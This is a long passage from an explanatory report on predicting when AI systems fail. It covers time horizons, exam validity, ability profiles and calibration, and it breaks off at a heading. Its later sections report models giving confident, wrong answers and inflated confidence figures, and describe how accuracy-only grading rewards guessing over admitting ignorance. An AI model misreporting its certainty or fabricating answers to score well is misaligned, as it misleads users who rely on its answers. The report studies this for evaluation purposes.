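A system with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 98% of software tasks that take a skilled person two minutes, 80% of those that take half an hour and 20% of those that take eight hours. The time a task takes a skilled person is therefore a strong predictor of whether the AI will succeed, which counts against any claim that AI failures have nothing to do with how hard a task is for people.

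The strength of this relationship varies, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

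Under the simple formula, success would fall from 98% to 80% over roughly that flat stretch. If the new curve is right, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will succeed at many of the short jobs people give it. But METR's tasks are about software, and METR (2026) says that the kinds of task common at each length strongly influence the results. The flat stretch may partly reflect which short tasks METR included.

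There are too few long tasks to measure the newest systems' horizons well. When METR enlarged its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Unexpected failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve by flattening it, which lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% one. Failing an easy task can therefore make a system look more capable on the headline measure, the 50% horizon. According to METR, fitting other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and increase their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

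Even a precise horizon would be easy to misread. METR (2026) explains that a two-hour horizon, for example, refers to the amount of human work an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work alone. AI systems are usually much faster than people at tasks they can do.

The evidence is thinner outside software, partly because METR's method needs a new study of human times for each benchmark, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and compared them across benchmarks. Most of a model's horizons fell within roughly a factor of ten of its overall horizon, which the paper calls "reasonably consistent". A model with an overall horizon of ten minutes could still have a horizon of one minute on one benchmark and 100 minutes on another. The comparison also left out benchmarks where a model's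 score barely changed with how long the tasks took humans. On most of these, the model got nearly everything right or did no better than chance, so its horizon couldn't be measured.

### Easy tasks are not safe tasks

Even where human difficulty predicts AI failure, AI may still make errors on easy tasks. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that questions people found easy were also easier for several families of language models. But they found errors at every level of difficulty, even in the larger and more heavily trained models.

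Those models are old, but a newer benchmark shows a similar pattern. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long jobs that involve operating a computer. It counts a task as hard for the agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1 on it, with partial credit. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents. The share was 57.4% for tasks that would take between half an hour and two hours, and 44.4% for tasks under half an hour, which the benchmark classes as easy for people.

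The tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for the agents as for people, so the time a task takes a person helps predict how hard it is for an agent. But the agents are unreliable even on the easy tasks. The paper attributes this to the need to read a screen and interact with it. Most people wouldn't call half an hour of computer work trivial, however, so we can't tell from these figures how often the agents fail at jobs that take a minute.

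### BrainBench

The weakest relationship between what humans find difficult and what AI finds difficult comes from a neuroscience test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, in which test-takers see two versions of a recent journal article's summary, one with plausibly altered findings, and choose the real one. The 171 human experts chose correctly 63.4% of the time and the LLMs 81.4%.

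Luo and colleagues then checked whether the items that were hard for people, out of the same 200, were also hard for LLMs. For people, they measured difficulty by the share who got an item right. For an LLM, they used how much less probable it rated the words of the false version than those of the real one. Items that were hard for one LLM tended to be hard for the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 between LLMs. Their order of difficulty had little in common with the experts', since the average rank correlation between an LLM and the experts was only 0.15.

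The contrast between 0.15 and 0.75 probably exaggerates the difference between people and LLMs. With two options, guessing scores 50%, so an expert average of 63.4% implies a lot of guessing. That makes the human measure of each item's difficulty noisy and pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero. The LLM measure records a margin rather than just a right or wrong answer, so the results of two LLMs can match more closely. But noise in the human answers can't explain why the LLMs agreed with one another. Their agreement shows that some items were consistently harder than others for the LLMs.

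BrainBench and METR's results are compatible because METR's tasks range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours, while BrainBench items are all of one kind. Mixing tiny and enormous tasks makes difficulty for humans look like a good predictor of AI success, just as mixing old and new systems makes two tests look closely related. Deciding which of two similar questions to trust an AI with is more like comparing BrainBench items, so a person's sense of which is harder may help very little.

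### Exams made for people

Construct validity is the question of whether a test measures the ability it is taken to measure in the population tested. An exam can have it for people and lack it for AI. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and only 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they claimed to. (These figures involve judgement. When a second expert reviewed a sample of the papers, the two agreed only moderately.)

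One of the examples Bean and colleagues give is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A student who can solve these problems can also multiply two awkward numbers, given time and paper, so the exam doesn't need to test that. But Bean and colleagues point out that a high score wouldn't predict how an LLM does with larger numbers.

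A licensing exam leaves out much more. If doctors who scored well on one went on to make fewer mistakes with patients, that would be good evidence that the exam is valid for doctors. But those doctors all had similar training, so there was no need to test whether they knew when they hadn't examined someone, or could tell when a chart belonged to a different patient.

Exam designers also have a reason to drop questions that every candidate gets right, because these don't separate strong candidates from weak ones. So a well-made human exam provides the least evidence about abilities that all its candidates share. An LLM that passes may have those abilities too, but we can't tell from the pass alone.

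The LLM's score may still be useful, but we can't rely on the exam's record of predicting human performance to interpret it. To establish a new record, someone would need to give many LLMs both the exam and the real work, and see whether their exam scores predict how well they do the work. The general factor can't show whether they do, since it comes from correlating tests with each other. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

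### What follows from a higher score

Comparing systems is the best-supported use of test scores. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.73, the system that scores higher on the first test, out of two chosen at random, will also score higher on the second about 76% of the time. For systems of the same size, Kearns's correlation of 0.48 implies about two-thirds of the time. A buyer who knows nothing else should therefore prefer the system with the higher general score, with more confidence when the gap is large. The size of a gap is harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index, like those on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

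Within a topic, a score alone predicts the system's average, but not whether it will get the easier questions right. On METR's software tasks, a system is more likely to complete a much shorter task than a much longer one, but BrainBench shows that among similar questions, how hard each one is for people may have almost no relation to how hard it is for an LLM.

A system's score on one topic only roughly predicts its score on another. The scores in Ilić and Gignac's study had a typical standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If two tests had a correlation of 0.73, predicting a system's score on one from its score on the other would leave a typical error of about 14 points. With a correlation of 0.48, the error would be about 18 points. These forecasts also assume that the new topic resembles the benchmarks in the studies, which are mostly questions with checkable answers. An LLM's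 high mark on the bar exam is a reason to try it on leases before trying one with a lower mark, but the buyer still has to test it on leases to find out how often it misreads them.

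## Ability profiles: matching what a task demands with what a system can do

A buyer who tests an LLM on a hundred leases learns how often it misreads leases, but would have to run new tests for employment contracts. An ability profile could save some of that work. It gives a system's measured level on each of several abilities instead of one overall score. If we also know how much of each ability a new task requires, we can estimate the system's chance of success before testing it on that task.

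Splitting up ability in this way should help if AI systems are strong in some respects and weak in others, as long as the list includes the abilities that matter for AI. Researchers disagree about which abilities those are.

### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating the demands of a question. Each rubric gives a score from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, ranging from natural science to everyday facts about one's own society.

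The other two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to read and finish the task. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have more volume than one sum and give more chances for a slip, but they don't require better arithmetic. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in a textbook or on the internet, where a model could have memorised the answer. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess.

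A level is meant to mean the same thing on every scale. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. The researchers estimated that about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and so on, and they used this as a rule of thumb for the other scales. The levels therefore measure a kind of difficulty for humans, split across 18 scales.

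The rule of thumb is loose. The researchers give the Sally–Anne test as an example of a task that might be level 4 for understanding other minds. The test asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. By the rule, only about one person in a thousand should get this right, but most five-year-olds do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to measured success rates, using an LLM to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to the world's population.

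### Reading off an ability level

The next step is to run a system on thousands of rated questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand on one scale. Success usually falls as demand rises, and the system's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which a fitted S-shaped curve passes 50%. This is the ability model again, applied to one scale at a time, with difficulties rated in advance rather than estimated from the results.

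Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The model should therefore get a little over half of level 4 questions right, more at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5. The score is easy to misread as mastery of everything up to level 4.

The same model got 62% of these science questions right overall, but that figure depends on the mix of questions. If testers added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3. Testing more systems wouldn't change that ability either, whereas it can change a general factor.

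Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the method of the same name, reports that one model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands more. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), written when *Nature* published the research in April, presents this as resolving the long debate over whether AI can reason. This finding may well resolve disputes between people who used easy tests and people who used hard ones, but it doesn't explain blunders on questions that almost everyone finds easy, which are a large part of the debate.

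Very few questions demand only one ability, so the scores for different abilities are less independent than they look. When the researchers plot success at level 4 of natural science, they include only questions that no other scale rates above 4. Many of those questions may also be level 4 for logic, so a system that is bad at logic will look worse at science than it is.

Ability scores above 5 need particular caution because the collection has few questions that hard. The fitting procedure also adds an artificial point, with zero success at level 20, and gives it half the total weight.

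### A lease question from start to finish

Suppose a tenant pastes a long lease into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord can raise the rent after six months. A clause near the beginning forbids this, but a schedule at the back makes an exception. The ratings and abilities below are invented, and the table leaves out the other 13 scales.

| Scale | What the question demands | What the system can do |
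|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied fields, including law | 3 | 4.6 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 4.8 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3.4 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 4.9 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 | 4.0 |

The system knows more than enough law, which is roughly what a pass on the bar exam would suggest, but it falls short on the scale in the third row. If the curve for that scale has a discrimination of 1, the system's chance of success at level 4 is 1/(1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%.

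The profile also suggests a remedy, which is for the tenant to paste in only the two passages that conflict. This might reduce the demand for identifying relevant information from 4 to 2, and the lowest chance on any row would then be about 80%. No one could have identified this remedy from a single overall score.

Comparing rows by eye ignores how demands combine. To make their predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead give the 18 ratings and the guessing figure to an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether the AI system will succeed.

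### Familiar tasks and new ones

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 LLMs on them. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% right and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. For each LLM, they then measured how well the assessor separated the questions the LLM would get right from those it would get wrong.

The researchers measured the assessor's predictions by AUROC, the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the LLM got right than to one the LLM got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, without any ratings.

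| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 LLMs, from ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average over 15 LLMs, from text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, from ratings | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, from text | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| o1, from ratings | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1, from text | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

(The averages give more weight to the more accurate LLMs.)

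The ratings help when the assessor has never seen the task before, and help a lot for GPT-4o, but they offer no advantage on familiar tasks. This is good evidence that the scales measure an aspect of difficulty that carries over between subjects. It also counts against the idea that an AI's failures are too strange to predict from any description people can understand.

The results for o1 are less encouraging. It was the strongest of the 15 LLMs and one of the first reasoning models, so it is the closest to current systems. On new benchmarks, the ratings predicted its failures hardly any better than the text did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to too few very hard questions and too little overlap in what the benchmarks demand. They expect better coverage to help, which is plausible, but they would have to add the questions and repeat the test to show it.

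Calibration held up better, with the assessor's predicted probabilities differing from actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A law firm could therefore estimate fairly well how many of a thousand varied questions an LLM would get wrong, but it would be much less able to predict which ones.

Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. It may be referring to AUROC, which the preprint reports as 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks. If Microsoft does mean that 88% of the predictions were correct, the baseline for GPT-4o is 71%, because the model answered that share of the preprint's questions correctly and always predicting success would have been right equally often.

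Good prediction also doesn't prove that AI abilities come in these 18 kinds. Zhou and colleagues found that an assessor using only six of the scales predicted nearly as well as one using all of them.

### How far the ratings depend on an AI

GPT-4o produced all 289,944 ratings because paying people would have been very expensive. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples, with three rating each one, and discussed any large disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random rating would produce. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion was 0.83.

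On a scale with six levels, agreement of 0.86 means that ratings typically differ by a little under one level. That's respectable for a rater, but it can change a single forecast a lot. If GPT-4o had given the lease question a 3 instead of a 4 for identifying relevant information, the estimated chance of success on that row would have been 60% instead of 35%. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied fields, which include law and medicine. The human raters had helped to develop the method, so people who know only the rubrics might agree less.

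GPT-4o was both the rater and the most predictable of the 15 LLMs on familiar tasks. Its role as rater is probably not the reason, because it was also the most predictable for the assessor that used only the text of the questions.

Even if the rater's scores matched people's perfectly, the method would still miss some failures. The nearly finished board that Bhatia's puzzle solver failed on would get low ratings on every cognitive scale, because it demands almost nothing of a person, and a profile built from thousands of harder boards would predict success. Only the atypicality scale might have given a warning, and that would have required information that such boards were missing from the training data. The first version of the method also covers only text, which leaves out the visual errors that were most common on DeepMind's exam of simple questions.

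### Scores relative to people

A profile can also show how far a system departs from the human pattern. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. They first describe three options for what the profile should include.

Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, make a short list that is easy to compare with human psychology, but it could leave out skills that people don't have. Morris and colleagues also warn that nobody has shown that AI systems with high scores on these tests do good practical work. Practical skills, such as writing or coding, matter more to a buyer but are hard to list in full. One European database has about 14,000. A third option is to score systems on the work people use them for. This may suit policymakers best, though the list would always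 be somewhat out of date because the uses keep changing.

Whichever list they choose, testers convert each result into a score relative to people:

score = (system's result − human average)/human standard deviation

A score of 1 means the system is one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting scores to the range from −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh all the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a system's scores across all the tasks in its profile.

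The example uses two of Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, a school mathematics competition where human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its standardized score is therefore (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it got 41% against a human average of 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, for a standardized score of −1.02.

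| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the scores. The newer model improved more on the task the older one did badly, so its mean rose and its index fell. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't show whether Gemini became less jagged overall.

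The example shows some problems that a longer list of tasks would not remove. Full marks on AIME give a score of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve in mathematics, which explains part of the fall in the index. Full marks on the visual puzzles give 1.57, so a system that made no mistakes on either test would have an index of 0.47 and count as slightly jagged.

The comparison groups differ as well. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME entrants as experts but compare the puzzle results with ordinary human performance. The general public would do far worse at AIME, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with that group. The indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.27.

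Even with perfect tests, the index measures only how unequal the scores are. A system that scored −2 on every task and one that scored +2 on every task would both have an index of 0. If human results follow a bell curve, the first would be worse than about 98% of people at each task. If it then improved to +1 in mathematics alone, its index would go up even though it had become more useful. A buyer who chose the system with the lowest index could get one that was bad at everything, so the index should be reported with at least the mean score, and preferably the whole profile.

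The index also does not capture unevenness within a task. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 2.29 would be the same whether the model missed AIME's hardest questions or its easiest.

Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a system's tested profile with the profile its users perceive. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get good answers out of the system, or that the tests don't resemble what users do with it. The comparison would be informative even without agreement on the right list of cognitive abilities.

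### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does list specific abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people, and makes each worth 10 points out of 100.

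| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers often hide this weakness by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread each time. That can work for a task that takes an afternoon, but they argue that it fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context.

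"A Definition of AGI" recommends reporting the whole ability profile because the total score can mislead. A system could score 90 out of 100 with no long-term memory, like an expert with amnesia. The paper also accepts that other weights would be reasonable. For example, if memory storage didn't count, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 90, or 63%.

Another choice is how far a strength should make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the total with a range of exponents. The usual formula of this kind is:

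total = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x is a system's mark on one ability, as a fraction of full marks, and p is the exponent. When p is 1, the total is the ordinary average, and a smaller p makes weak abilities count for more. With p at 0.5, GPT-5's total falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, both totals approach 0 because both systems score 0 on memory storage. The profile doesn't depend on p, which is a good reason to prefer it to any of the totals.

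### Whether human categories fit AI

Psychologists derived the Cattell–Horn–Carroll abilities by studying which test scores correlate across people. The theory therefore describes how people differ, and AI systems may not differ in the same ways.

The detailed marks suggest that they don't always. Long-term memory retrieval includes both producing ideas fluently and recalling facts without making things up. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for accuracy. On speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic and nothing for the other seven tests. An overall mark of 3 for speed describes neither what these models did well nor what they did badly. (Part of the reason is that GPT-4 couldn't take several of the speed tests at all and GPT-5 handled images and sound slowly.)

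Zhou and colleagues left some human categories out for this reason. They consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems", yet these two make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. Zhou and colleagues drew their list from work on animals and machines as well as people, but they still chose abilities that people would understand.

A defender of the human list can say that it answers a different question, namely whether a machine can do everything a well-educated adult can do. Answering that requires a checklist of what adults can do, whether or not machines that have one of these abilities tend to have the others. The checklist also covers very simple abilities that exams for people leave out. One sample question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

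The human categories seem fine as a checklist, but they are a much less safe basis for predicting results on untested tasks. Good scores on three working-memory tests predict success on a fourth only if performance on working-memory tasks is correlated in AI systems, and the theory's long record with people can't establish that.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory from the way people apply it. Psychologists didn't design the theory to reach a verdict on AI, but the people who applied it to AI had to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and define a pass. They need to disclose those decisions even if the theory is sound.

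### Automated searches for weak regions

Any fixed list of abilities can miss a weakness that nobody anticipated. Two methods from 2025 use language models to generate the list instead.

*EvalTree* (2025) sorts the questions in an existing benchmark into a tree of capabilities. A language model first briefly describes the capability that each question tests. A second program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. The method uses these numbers to divide the questions into groups, then into smaller and smaller subgroups. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions below it. Testers then calculate the system's success rate at every point on the tree and look for branches where it is unusually low.

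This approach might reveal that a system scoring 80% in mathematics is near-perfect at algebra but poor at geometry, and that its trouble with geometry is confined to rotation problems. Evaluators don't have to decide beforehand to test rotation separately.

With so many groups, though, some will look weak by luck. Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of getting any question right, with no weak regions, and that testers divide 4,000 questions into 200 groups of 20. The system has about a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer right in any one group, so about six of the 200 groups will show a success rate of 60% or less, and each will have a plausible name. Testers can check for this by writing new questions for each suspect group and testing the system again.

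The method also groups questions by how a language model describes them, which may not match how the system being tested processes them. For example, it might group a nearly finished board from Bhatia's puzzle with all the other boards under "solving sliding-tile puzzles". And it can't find a weakness that no question in the benchmark tests.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, get round that last limit by having one model, the "scientist", invent new, open-ended tasks to probe another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the scientist. They tried this on GPT, Claude and Llama models and report that it revealed thousands of capabilities, as well as surprising failures. The scoring is also automatic, and it agreed closely with human judgements in large surveys.

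The number of capabilities is a poor measure of how broad a system is, since it depends on how finely the scientist divides them. Adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers could count as one capability or two. The failures are more useful, but they come from tasks that a model chose as worth trying, so their frequency doesn't predict how often a user will see one. A scientist that shares the subject's blind spots may also never test them, which is most likely when the two are copies of the same model. A person who knows what people take for granted may still be more likely to think of such a test, as Bhatia did with his puzzle solver.

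## Predicting a single failure: stated confidence, outside predictors and second opinions

An ability profile can help a law firm estimate how many of a thousand answers will be wrong, but a tenant with a question about a lease wants to know whether to rely on a single answer. A warning that this answer may be wrong could come from the system's own confidence, from an assessor trained on the system's past mistakes, or from a second AI system that gives a different answer.

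### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A system has good discrimination if it tends to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A system can have one without the other. The table shows three invented systems that each get 80 out of 100 questions right.

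| Stated confidence | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 100% on 50 answers (all right), 60% on the other 50 (30 right) | Yes | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | No | 1 | 0.19 |

AUROC measures discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ties in confidence count half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

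The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence never changes, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check, even with a record of marked answers. The third is far too confident and has the worst Brier score, but anyone who has marked a few dozen of its answers can work out that an answer given at 98% is wrong. A user with such a record can translate a badly calibrated number into an accurate one.

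### What models know and what users notice

As an LLM writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A researcher with access to those probabilities can see how strongly it favoured answer B over answer C, but ordinary users see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's confidence users can pick up from the text.

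Participants read a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 or 0.60 for each model, not much better than guessing.

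Participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were right more often than they were, probably partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions roughly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the set included many that the models were unsure about, and the two models got only 55% and 50% right. Someone with a fair idea of how GPT-3.5 does on ordinary exam questions would have overestimated its accuracy here. The gap in discrimination is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because both figures come from the same ones.

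In a second experiment, the LLMs' explanations varied in length and opened with wording that expressed being sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People trusted the "sure" answers much more. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of whether the answers were right were noticeably better.

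Participants' own answers were no more accurate than the LLM's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if you can get a better one elsewhere, and most participants knew little about the subjects. They picked the LLM's answer in 82% of the multiple-choice responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM would have been right 39% of the time.

### Asking newer models for a number

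Users can also ask a model how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that confidence changes too little with difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

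To test this, the team used questions that differed only in difficulty. They gave each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated chance of success averaged 34%, but the true figure was under 10%.

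Over the whole set, models marketed for reasoning stated confidence much closer to their accuracy, averaging 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The worst of these, Claude Haiku 3, was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar failure in small open models, which state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so asking for a number can lose information that the model has.

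ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Some were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed every answer and honestly stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103.

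The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated, but the two leading models' Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it can't isolate calibration. It is more useful to measure how much each score improves on stating the same confidence for every question. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% throughout would have scored 0.143. The one human tester, who had a minute per question and internet access, was right 70.5% of the time. Stating 70.5% throughout would have scored 0.208, and the tester scored 0.105.

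By that standard, the tester was better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt. About half of the tester's improvement could have come from recognising which of the four kinds each question was, since the tester got 92% of the spatial puzzles right but only 28% of the unknowable questions. One tester is too few to draw conclusions about people in general.

The results for some of the most recent models are mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions from evidence, found Claude Fable 5 close to calibrated under the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident under the harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence under both and was right about 82% of the time. Under the harder condition, the audit lists 118 of its answers with a confidence of 90% or more, of which 22 were wrong, and five with lower confidence,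 of which four were wrong. Lower confidence from GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but most of its errors came with high confidence. If it had stated 82% for every answer, it would have been calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped users tell which answers were wrong.

### Why tests reward guessing

In May 2025 a researcher asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation.

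The first part explains why a model gets such facts wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

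The second part is about why later training doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

The version published in *Nature* the following April, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy alone.

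The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with a chance p of being right can expect this from answering:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty as two points.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. Once the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, because it could guess when wrong answers carried no penalty.

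Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer each question twice, compare its two answers and give none if they conflict. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this cut wrong answers for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also cut right ones, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the method. The method also can't catch mistakes that a model makes every time. DeepMind's exam of simple questions suggested that these can be a large share of a good model's errors.

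Most of the team worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, and the company could reward "I don't know" in its own training without waiting for public benchmarks to change. Kalai and colleagues would answer that accuracy scores influence which models developers pick and customers adopt, so the more honest model has trouble competing.

Their argument explains the lack of "I don't know" answers better than it explains GPT-5.6 Sol's 98%. If a test grades the answer but not the stated confidence, a model loses no marks by answering every question and adding that it is only 10% sure. Such scoring gives developers no reason to make the stated confidence accurate, but it doesn't reward inflating it either.

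### Assessors and the cost of declining

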